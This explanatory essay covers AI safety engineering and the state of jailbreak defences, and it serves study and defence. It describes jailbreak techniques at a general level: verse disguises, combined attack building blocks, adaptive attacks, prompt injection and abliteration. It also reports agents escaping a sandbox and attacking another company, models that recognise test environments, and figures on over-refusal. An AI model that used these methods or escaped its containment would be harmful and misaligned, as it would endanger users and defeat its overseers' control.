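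Each of these guarantees depends on its checker being right. If the checker fails to recognise a dangerous recipe written in verse, BEAVER will count the poem as a pass, even though it calculates the poem's probability correctly. Each guarantee also covers only one prompt or a random selection from a chosen set. If one prompt in a million unlocked a forbidden answer, a certificate based on random selection could correctly show that the share of risky prompts is close to zero, but an attacker who found that prompt could use it every time.

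## Can a system be safe if the model inside it makes errors?

Nobody can prove that a large language model will never give a harmful answer, so a system that contains one has to be safe despite some errors. Yampolskiy's argument rules out such a system because it equates lasting safety with a hundred years of zero bugs. Aircraft designers, by contrast, expect parts to fail and try to arrange the rest of the machine so that it keeps flying.

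### The arithmetic of a hundred years

Suppose an AI makes a billion decisions a second. Over a century it makes about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ of them. Call this number *N*. If each decision has the same small probability *p* of being wrong, whatever happened before, the chance that all of them are right is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-Np}$$

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli use the same formula for computers on which lives depend. For a 50% chance of a century without an error, *Np* must be about 0.69, so *p* must be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

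That calculation is pessimistic because it treats every error as fatal. If only one error in a billion were fatal, the AI could make an error every five seconds for a hundred years and have about an even chance of never making a fatal one. People can reduce the share of errors that are fatal without improving the model, for example by limiting what it controls.

The formula also treats errors as independent, but a bug tends to cause another error whenever the same trigger returns. If errors came in bursts of a thousand, the same average error rate would produce a thousandth as many separate incidents, and the chance of a century without errors would rise from 50 to 99.9 per cent.

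Time alone also does not make a program worse. Butler and Finelli point out that software does not wear out, and that its failures look random only because it receives unpredictable inputs from its surroundings. A hundred years is a demanding period because new inputs keep arriving and, in Yampolskiy's scenario, the system keeps rewriting itself.

Another way to do the sum is to start from a yearly risk of catastrophe, however it arises. The result depends almost entirely on how that risk changes:

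| Yearly risk | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 37% | 0 |
| 1%, then 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% and so on | 95% | 0 |
| 1%, halving every year | 98% | 98% |
| 1%, doubling every year | 0 | 0 |

A risk that never reaches zero can therefore leave a 98 per cent chance of permanent survival, if it falls fast enough. In the second row, the risk falls too slowly to leave such a chance, but the chance of survival would take about 10³⁰ years to fall to 50 per cent. In the last row, the chance of survival falls to 18 per cent after seven years.

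These are assumptions about the future, and the arithmetic doesn't show which is right. Yampolskiy expects something like the last row in the long run. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that defenders can "keep up for a while", but that the gap in intelligence eventually becomes too big. Someone who expects engineers to learn from each accident faster than the systems become more dangerous will find one of the middle rows more likely.

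Industries that take safety seriously also set limits on failure that are above zero. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement that civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. For one critical system in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, this allows about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. Humanity would want a far lower limit for risks to its own survival, but that would still be a weaker requirement than having zero bugs.

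### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

The airliner requirement excluded software faults. Even if a program met such a standard, its makers could not practically confirm this by running it.

Butler and Finelli consider a system that should have at most a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for ten billion hours on average before failing. Engineers testing ten copies at once would expect to wait 114,155 years for the first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. One failure would also be too few to estimate the failure rate reliably.

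A long test without any failure proves surprisingly little. Littlewood and Strigini calculate what an observer with no other evidence should believe after *t*₀ hours of perfect working. The probability that the program will survive another *t* hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about one chance in a thousand of lasting another million. Testers would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing, which takes more than 100,000 years, to have even odds of a billion more. An observer can start with more confidence, but then most of the final confidence comes from that starting belief and very little from the test.

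Fixing bugs during testing doesn't make the method workable. In one experimental program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to repair 23 bugs to meet the flight standard. At ten inputs a second, the last bug would take about 340,000 years to appear.

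A popular chatbot accumulates operating hours much faster than an aircraft. A million copies running day and night would complete a billion hours in six weeks. But the result would apply only to that version of the model, which companies replace every few months, and only to the ways people had used it. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability in one environment cannot be carried over to another, so a billion hours of homework help would be little evidence of how the model would run a laboratory. And if the failure being tested for would end civilisation, the test has to be run where that failure cannot do its damage.

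So the system has to be tested in artificial surroundings, which may leave out what matters. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in new ways when employees began to use it. OpenAI's earlier evaluations had not captured these failures, and the company paused access while it built new evaluations. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) adds that an AI might recognise features found only in the test environment and behave well only there, a difficulty that aircraft software does not present.

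A developer's good record also helps only a little. If ten earlier products all met a standard and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it. They consider even this optimistic, because the new product may differ from the old ones in some important way. This concern applies to AI because a more capable model is designed to differ from its predecessors.

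*Design for validation* reports that the British Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, an airliner that depends on computers to fly, although the authority's head of avionics admitted that it could not fully verify the software. Butler and Finelli thought society could only accept a failure rate high enough to measure or stop asking for experimental proof of a low one, and they liked neither option.

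### Layers that fail together

Engineers try to reach very low failure rates by combining parts that each fail much more often. Suppose three safeguards each miss one dangerous action in a thousand. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same action only once in a billion. But if an action that gets past the first safeguard has a 50% chance of getting past the second, and then the same chance of getting past the third, one dangerous action in 4,000 gets through. That is 250,000 times as many as if the misses were independent.

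Butler and Finelli describe a similar case in which three versions of a program vote on each answer and the majority wins. Each version is wrong once in a million runs. If the versions run once a second and fail independently, the system has about a one in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. If they don't fail independently, the chance could be anything from zero to about one in 100. A century of testing might not show whether the versions fail independently, because they can fail together too rarely to be seen in the test but still far too often to meet the standard.

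John Knight and the safety engineer Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986. They ran a million inputs through 27 versions of one program, which different people had written separately. On average, a version failed on seven inputs in 10,000, according to Butler and Finelli. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 170 of the million inputs. The actual number was so much higher that they could reject independence with 99 per cent confidence.

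One reason is that different programmers make similar mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini give another, which applies even if the programmers have nothing in common: some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a tenth of those and on none of the rest. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in a million, but in this example they do so on one in 10,000. Adding the second version therefore makes the system ten times safer, not a thousand times.

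The same problem arises when one AI model checks another, because two models that learned from much the same text may find the same cases hard. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several different models to detect malicious inputs, but their calculation of the benefit also assumes that the models fail independently. That assumption is less plausible when an attacker is searching for an input that gets past every layer.

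Safeguards of different kinds are less likely to share a weakness. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how it afterwards combined monitoring, training for good behaviour and restrictions on access so that they back each other up. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models on computers with no live connection to the internet, and it has teams of its strongest models look for ways to escape.

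A safety layer can also be so simple that it may have no faults. Suppose a complex controller fails dangerously on one occasion in 10,000, and engineers are 99.9 per cent sure that a simple cut-off switch always works. Both can fail together only if the switch has a fault, so the chance of disaster on each occasion is at most one in ten million. This holds even if a faulty switch would always fail when it was needed. The calculation assumes that the engineers' doubts about the controller and the switch are unrelated. If the controller is an AI that is trying to cause harm, the one in 10,000 figure no longer applies, and safety depends entirely on the switch.

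### A small trusted part around a large untrusted one

*Guaranteed safe AI* is a more ambitious version of the simple switch. In a position paper, Dalrymple and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose surrounding an AI with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks whether the AI meets the specification according to the world model and produces a certificate that others can inspect.

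For example, an AI might control the heater of a chemical tank that is at 80 degrees and must never exceed 90. In the world model, a minute of heating adds at most 2 degrees. If the AI proposes heating for ten minutes, the verifier calculates that the tank could reach 100 degrees and rejects the plan. If the AI proposes five minutes, the verifier approves. Nobody needs to trust the AI or understand how it chose its plan, because the verifier checks only the plan.

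The certificate is only as reliable as the world model. If a cooling valve sticks and each minute of heating adds 3 degrees, the approved plan heats the tank to 95 degrees. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore ask for a world model that covers every relevant effect and, where possible, overestimates the danger. Assuming 4 degrees a minute would rule out some harmless plans but protect against the faulty valve.

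Dalrymple and colleagues allow safety guarantees weaker than a proof. The verifier may instead calculate an upper limit on the probability of harm, or estimate that limit more accurately as computing power increases. Ideally, public deliberation would set the acceptable level of risk. They defend the approach by comparing it with the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but engineers with better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

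In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) call proof the only path to controllable general AI. They want computer chips that run only programs with a machine-checked proof that they obey certain rules. The idea builds on *proof-carrying code*, software that comes with a proof of its own compliance. DNA synthesisers, drones and chip factories would also require proofs, to stop a terrorist with an AI-designed virus at every stage. They expect the approved programs to be mostly ordinary code, because the workings of neural networks seem too messy to verify. AI would discover useful methods, and other AI tools would rewrite these as code that a computer can check.

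Their central argument is that "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible." This is true mathematically, but, as with seL4 and CompCert, the guarantee fails if the proof's assumptions about the world are wrong. Bridge builders guard against wrong assumptions by making a bridge stronger than their calculations require. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that programmers could do the same, because software usually has no measurable load to allow for. The tank does have one, in degrees per minute, but nobody knows which quantity would need a safety margin in a chatbot that talks to millions of people.

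Even a rule that looks simple can fail to keep a system safe. A thief with a stolen password satisfies the rule that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials, which Tegmark and Omohundro consider quite easy to specify. They also mention that for 15 years the code protecting US nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was eight zeros. A proof that the missiles would launch only with the correct code could have been correct for all of that time, even though the code was easy to guess.

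A DNA synthesiser poses a harder problem, because a rule that its products must be "provably safe for humans" requires a theory of what any molecule might do in a human body. A list of banned sequences is much easier to enforce, but it does not cover a virus nobody has seen before. The scheme also requires every maker of powerful chips to take part, because an AI could run without a proof on chips from any maker that stayed out.

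Supporters can reply that partial guarantees are still valuable. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting where a breach would be worst, such as nuclear weapons, biological laboratories and the chips that run advanced AI, and with properties that people already know how to state. They would have humans write the specification and AI help find omissions. Their argument is persuasive for verified locks on dangerous equipment, but much less so for a general AI that provably never harms anyone.

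Progress by 2026 has been uneven in this way. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro said the two really hard steps were writing verified code and finding the proofs. AI has since made both much easier, as the verified compression program lean-zip and the 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem show. Lean also accepted a false proof in the same year, which gives reason to doubt Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that even the most powerful AI could not pass off an incorrect theorem, although independent checkers reduce that danger. Language models have been harder to verify. Guarantees such as BEAVER's don't use a full specification, and they don't model what happens after someone reads the answer.

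### Safety cases

A developer who cannot prove a system safe can still explain why it should be safe enough and let others challenge the reasoning. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a *safety case* as a report that makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Such reports are common in aviation and nuclear power. In a safety case for the chemical tank, the developer might claim that the tank will not burst, because the verifier rejects plans that would overheat it and a relief valve opens if the verifier is wrong. The evidence would be a proof for the verifier and test records for the valve. Because the argument relies on these safeguards, it could succeed even if the AI made mistakes every day.

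In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before developers continue any *reinforcement learning* run on their most advanced models. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and the training program rewards success. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody planned.

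According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines ask developers to clean up training tasks that reward cheating, keep records that nobody can alter, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested. They cover only this stage of training, not the model's later use. In the process described in 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the case for a training run, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review it, and each of them can veto the run. If nobody answers an urgent alarm in time, the run pauses automatically.

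The dissenting report matters because a safety case can be persuasive but wrong. If OpenAI's strongest models spend 1,000 hours trying to break out of a training cluster and fail, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives only even odds that the cluster will withstand another 1,000 hours of the same attack. That estimate would not apply to a more capable model, because its attack would be different. The safety case therefore needs an explanation of why the cluster should hold, and an independent critic is more likely than the case's author to notice if that explanation is missing.

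Specialists in safety engineering want safety cases to be more than a new label for existing practice. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) find significant limitations in earlier work on safety cases for advanced AI. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi did not know whether OpenAI's plan would be enough, but thought that carrying it out in full would put the company far ahead of current practice. By 18 November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing model releases.

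On 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building more powerful systems, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. To compare models, OpenAI suggested a combination of tests, including *perplexity*, which scores how well a model predicts the next word or word fragment. Perplexity could help to decide when a developer must stop and present a safety case, but it doesn't measure whether the monitoring works, because two models with the same score may differ in how easy they are to monitor.

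## Why can deployed models be made to do what their developers forbid, and is it getting harder?

Developers put filters and monitors around a model because its own refusals are unreliable. The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* explains that developers teach a model to refuse by showing it thousands of requests that it should not answer, from which it learns to recognise others. This training only makes a refusal the most probable reply to requests that resemble the examples. Because the model has no fixed rule to refuse, different wording can make a refusal improbable again.

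### Why a trained refusal gives way

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses in this training. One is that its aims can conflict. Developers train the same model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims seldom clash in ordinary use, but an attacker can write a prompt that the model can't refuse without breaking an instruction it has learned to follow. The reply then depends on which tendency is stronger in that context.

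The other weakness is the narrowness of refusal training. Models are trained on an enormous range of text, including rare languages, codes and verse, but the examples used to teach refusal are far less varied. A model can therefore interpret a request in an unusual form even when the request resembles none of those examples. The Star reports that researchers in Italy got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems by putting their requests into elaborate verse.

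Wei and his colleagues tried attacks based on both ideas against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then leading models. For every request in a set taken from the developers' own red-teaming, at least one attack produced a harmful answer. Those models are long out of date, but the explanation implies that greater capability alone will not solve the problem. A more capable model can interpret more kinds of disguised requests, so its refusal training has to cover more.

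Sometimes a model does what its developer forbids because it lacks a fact that no training could supply. In April 2026 the security firm LayerX found that Claude would attack a computer network if the user claimed to be testing the network's defences. Companies hire people to do this, and a chatbot can't see who owns the network. According to The Star, the loophole was still open weeks after LayerX reported it to Anthropic. Closing it might stop some criminals, but it could also stop companies from checking their own defences.

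### Classifiers and wrongly refused requests

A *classifier* is a separate, usually smaller, model that flags or blocks harmful requests and answers. It only judges text, so it is less exposed to the conflict between obeying and refusing. It also makes attacks harder, because a prompt must now pass the check on requests, get the model to answer, and produce an answer that passes the check on answers. A disguised request may pass the first check and still lead to a plainly worded answer that the classifier recognises.

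In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic described classifiers trained on machine-written examples generated from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow and block. The company then invited outsiders to attack a prototype. In more than 3,000 hours, 183 people failed to find a single technique that would get full answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype also refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run.

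Anthropic tested a revised version of its classifiers on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. The success rate was 86 per cent without classifiers and 4.4 per cent with them. The revised version refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary traffic and needed 23.7 per cent more computing power. In a public contest in February 2025, four people got past all eight levels of a demonstration system, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

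Nearly all of a chatbot's users are harmless, so even an extra refusal rate of 0.38 per cent can block far more harmless users than attackers. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 is an attempt to make a weapon. In a million conversations, the classifiers would face ten such attempts and wrongly refuse about 3,800 other people. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a lower rate of 0.05 per cent for Anthropic's successor system, which would wrongly refuse about 500.

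The successor saves computation by checking in two stages. The first stage uses the model's internal calculations to check every exchange, and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more computation. The classifier reads the question and answer together, which helps it catch answers that look innocent on their own. The system adds only about 1 per cent to the computation required. Red-teamers spent 1,700 hours on it and found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. These results come from the system's own developer and cover a narrow range of subjects, mainly weapons capable of mass casualties.

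A model can also be safe at the expense of usefulness without any classifier. Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, in *FORTRESS*, gave older models 1,010 harmful requests written by experts, along with a harmless version of each. They scored both the risk in the harmful answers and the refusals of harmless requests out of 100:

| Model | Risk | Refusal of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 |
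| o1 (OpenAI) | 21.69 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06 |

The safer models refused more harmless requests, but the size of this trade-off varied. OpenAI's o1 had a somewhat higher risk score than Claude but wrongly refused about a quarter as many requests.

Companies now combine several of these measures. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models in July 2026, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes their safeguards as the company's most robust yet. In the largest model, Sol, classifiers check the output as the model writes it. They can pause the answer and send it to a larger model for review, Cyber Security News reports. OpenAI also looks for patterns across an account's conversations to tell persistent attackers from legitimate security researchers.

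Having several layers of safeguards proved useful that autumn, when one layer had largely failed. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's next flagship model in several configurations. With the biological classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests from a test on evading screening, although earlier models had refused in the same situation. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only those would not have revealed that the model's own refusals had largely gone and that the classifiers were responsible for almost all the refusals.

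### What expert attackers achieve

Yampolskiy remarks that people have probably got every language model to do something unintended, but even a single rude reply would count. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, looks for a more serious failure called a *universal jailbreak*, a single technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour rather than one answer. It found such a jailbreak in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025.

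*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about the team's work, compares how long it took to break two models released six months apart. The older one took about ten minutes and the newer one more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. Part of that increase came from closing a known hole, because the team broke the older model with an attack that was already public. Even so, Davies said he would have been very happy six months earlier to hear that a model would take seven hours.

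The improvement was narrow. One model withstood the team for about five hours when the requests concerned biological misuse, but for only about ten minutes when they concerned other kinds of harm. A company can truthfully report strong safeguards on the same day that users post offensive answers from the same model, because it has concentrated on the requests that could do the most damage. The time also varied between companies, from about 30 minutes to about five hours for their latest models.

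Davies also tested whether models become harder to break simply because they become more capable. He compared each model's resistance in a public contest with its score on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. More capable models did a little better, but capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the large gains to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training against attacks. This agrees with what Wei and his colleagues expected in 2023. The founders of the security company Gray Swan also argue, on the podcast Latent Space, that leading models do not automatically become safer as they grow.

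The Institute kept finding jailbreaks in new models in 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the Institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. Developing it took six hours. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the Institute from checking whether the changes worked, according to Yellow's *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. Callahan reports in the trade publication Forkast that the Institute also found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol.

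The drop from seven hours in 2025 to six does not show that safeguards have stopped improving. The two figures may concern different kinds of request, and each describes only one model. The attackers had also had more practice. Davies said that his team developed more sophisticated methods every time developers made progress, so safeguards could have improved even if the time needed to break them stayed the same. He expected attacks to become more complex and thought developers were "a long way from cracking it" against determined opponents.

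### What a jailbreak costs

A hostile government can easily spare six hours of a specialist's time, but that requirement rules out most people who would try a chatbot on impulse. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in California, tested leading models against easier attacks, using techniques that anyone could find or adapt from public sources.

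The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as ways of framing a request or changing its form, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 from building blocks that tend to work. The team tested these attacks on 360 harmful requests in five areas (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats). To save money, it tried each attack on a few requests first and continued only with the attacks that did well. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the requests in at least one area.

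The results for the newest models, tested in July 2026, fall into two groups:

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one at random, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than 14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than 14,200 |

The last two costs, from *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), are statistical lower limits because the search never succeeded in those two cases. On Grok, about one random combination in 16 was a universal jailbreak, so finding one cost little. More than three quarters of the expert's combinations also worked on Grok. The expert mostly exploited the same weak points as the random search, but more effectively.

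FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says the 58 dollars is enough for an attack that extracts harmful information in every area tested. But the technical report's definition requires success in only one area, and none of the 385 expert-built attacks was universal for Grok 4.5 in biology. Ten were universal in biology for the previous version, Grok 4.3. The developer evidently fixed those weaknesses, while the other four areas stayed as bad or got worse. As in the Institute's tests, a model became harder to break on one subject but not in general.

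Other testers found similar weaknesses that month. Constantin (2026) reports in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that researchers at the networking equipment maker Cisco got biological weapons information out of major chatbots within five turns of conversation. Success rates reached 88 per cent, and no model was fully resistant.

### What it means that a model "held"

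Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 1,500 particular attacks, but FAR.AI's search could have missed successful attacks even within its own collection. If three in every 1,000 possible combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would contain none that worked about 5 per cent of the time. The random search therefore can't confidently rule out a success rate of 0.3 per cent, which would mean 300,000 working jailbreaks among 100 million combinations.

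The scoring was also conservative. Timm and colleagues had an AI model grade the answers and checked its verdicts against human judgements on 600 examples. The grader counted only 2.3 per cent of failed attempts as successes, but it missed 23.6 per cent of real successes. A technique that worked on 90 per cent of requests might therefore score about 69 per cent and miss the threshold. This makes the bad results for Grok and Gemini more convincing and the zeros for the other two models somewhat less so. However, the team first screened those two at a medium level of reasoning, at which models are generally easier to jailbreak, and they still resisted the attacks.

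The most important limit is that the team used only attacks fixed in advance. It left out *adaptive* attacks, in which a program or person changes each attempt based on how the model responded to the last one. These take more resources but work better against strong defences. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks defeated twelve published defences, most of them more than 90 per cent of the time.

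The two kinds of test gave very different results for GPT-5.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in 1,500 attacks, although the Institute's experts had broken the model's cyber safeguards in six hours. OpenAI may have fixed that weakness before FAR.AI ran its test, but the successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had the same pair of results. Experts could therefore break both models, but it was not true that anyone could do so with little effort and for almost any purpose.

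Both statements matter, but for different attackers. A person with a grudge but little time is likely to give up on a model that takes hours of expert work to jailbreak, or to try another one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* warns mainly that an attacker refused by one model can move to the weakest one available. A government or a well-funded criminal group can easily afford 14,200 dollars. A draft rating scheme from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, scores how easily people can find and use a jailbreak separately from what it lets them do, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

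### Millions of attempts

Gray Swan has published the largest recent set of results. It sells AI security services, but it also runs public contests and tests new models against the attacks that people invent there. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For three models released in November 2026, the figures were:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
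|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates are low for one attempt, but an attacker can try again. If every attempt had the same independent 1.4 per cent chance of success, 49 attempts would give about even odds of at least one success. Real attempts differ, and a company may ban the account before it makes that many. But iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the tracker also found that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. A single success counts as a break in this test, which is a much weaker result than a technique that works on three quarters of all requests.

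In Gray Swan's contest that month, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model 157,308 times, or in about 2.8 per cent of attempts. Participants broke every model in the contest's ranking, with success rates ranging from 0.3 per cent of attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Most participants, however, failed to break any model. Only 1,179 succeeded, with an average of 133 breaks each. If each message had had a 2.8 per cent chance of working, whoever sent it, a person who sent 100 messages would have had about a 94 per cent chance of at least one break. Many of the unsuccessful participants may have given up after a few messages, but skill probably also explains much of the difference. A small number of people can break these models repeatedly. When they publish a technique, others can use it, but The Star reports that some keep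 their discoveries private so that companies will not fix the flaws.

Gray Swan also tests *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something, such as a web page, that the model reads while working for somebody else. Like a jailbreak, it exploits the model's tendency to follow instructions, but the victim is the user. iAfrica reports that the hidden instructions succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 per cent against Nemotron. Fakti reports 64.7 per cent for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The gap between the best and worst models is even wider than for weapons requests, and open-weight models generally did worse than closed ones.

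### Models that anyone can download

An *open-weight* model is one whose weights the developer has published, so anyone with enough computing power can run it. This removes most of the safeguards, because classifiers and account monitoring depend on requests passing through the company's own computers. A person who has downloaded the weights can run the model without any filter, and no one else sees the requests.

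That leaves only the trained refusals, which are part of the weights. Users can train the model further on examples of compliance, or use a technique called *abliteration* to remove its capacity to refuse. The Star describes a tool that does this with very little effort. One security executive said it was very complicated a year earlier, but "now you can just do it from your phone." Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* says that for the largest models the outcome is uncertain and the process can damage the model's abilities. It also points out that nobody can recall a published model. A company can fix a new jailbreak in a closed model for every user the same day, while the developer of an open model can only publish a better version and hope that people with bad intentions switch to it.

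Some open-weight models barely need jailbreaking. The safety nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, a set of tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with possible military or criminal uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. FAR.AI's researchers used a jailbroken copy of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of their harmful test requests. They also had open-weight models rate some of those requests because closed models frequently refused to.

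The UK AI Security Institute's report on trends up to late 2025 cited estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to eight months. If that gap persists, even a perfect safeguard on a closed model would keep a dangerous ability out of general reach for less than a year. Developers who want to publish weights can reduce the danger without relying on refusals by leaving the most dangerous material out of the training data. An attacker who removes every safeguard from such a model still has to supply the missing knowledge.

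## What have deployed models been used for, or done, that their developers did not intend?

Yampolskiy has remarked that people have got every model to do something its developer did not intend. Besides jailbreaks, this includes a prompt that makes a model better at arithmetic, a lonely user who treats a chatbot as a friend, a spy who uses one to break into companies, and an AI agent that hacks a government website when its user asked only for research. These cases have different implications for safety. If an ability turns up after release, the developer underestimated the model in testing. An unplanned use can hurt people even if nobody breaks a rule. Deliberate misuse gets past the developer's safeguards. When a model does harm that nobody asked for, the fault lies in the model or with the people who decided what it could access.

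### Abilities found after release

In 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 already on sale became much better at arithmetic, with no change to its weights, if the words "Let's think step by step" came before its answer. Its score rose from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent on one set of word problems, and from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent on a harder set. The phrase works because the model reads what it has already written, so each intermediate result helps it produce the next. Anyone who had tested the model only with plain questions would have concluded that it could hardly do such problems. Developers now train models to reason in steps without being told, and the phrase adds little to the newest ones.

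Something similar happened with a more dangerous skill, finding software flaws. The Arizona State University team that searched the Linux kernel in 2026 doubled the number of flaws older GPT models found, and did so only by organising the models' work differently.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed published methods of improving a trained model, such as better prompts, access to tools, and generating several answers and choosing the best. To compare them, they estimated how much computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. For most of the methods, it was more than five times as much, and for some more than 20 times. At the time, the computing power used in the largest training runs was growing four- or fivefold a year, so one good method could match about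 a year of that growth.

The estimate is rough. Davidson and colleagues relied on other people's benchmark results, and the gains from two techniques can't simply be multiplied, because both may correct the same weakness. A technique that the developer already uses before release adds nothing afterwards. But a developer who finds that a model is just short of a dangerous ability should expect outsiders to close the gap, probably without spending much. When the techniques required further training, it typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

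### Companionship and personal advice

People also use chatbots in ways their makers had not planned. OpenAI and Anthropic sold theirs mainly as assistants for work and study, and in 2025 both examined how often people used them for emotional support.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used automated classifiers to sort messages from about 1.1 million conversations. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9 per cent of messages, and games and role-play for 0.4 per cent. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) examined about 4.5 million conversations and classed 2.9 per cent as emotional or personal. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5 per cent of conversations.

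These shares are much smaller than public discussion suggested. In April 2025 an article in Harvard Business Review ranked therapy and companionship as the leading use of generative AI, based on posts in online forums, where people are more likely to describe a moving conversation than a request to shorten an email. The companies' logs are a better guide to frequency, although they cover only the companies' own chatbots and leave out companion apps.

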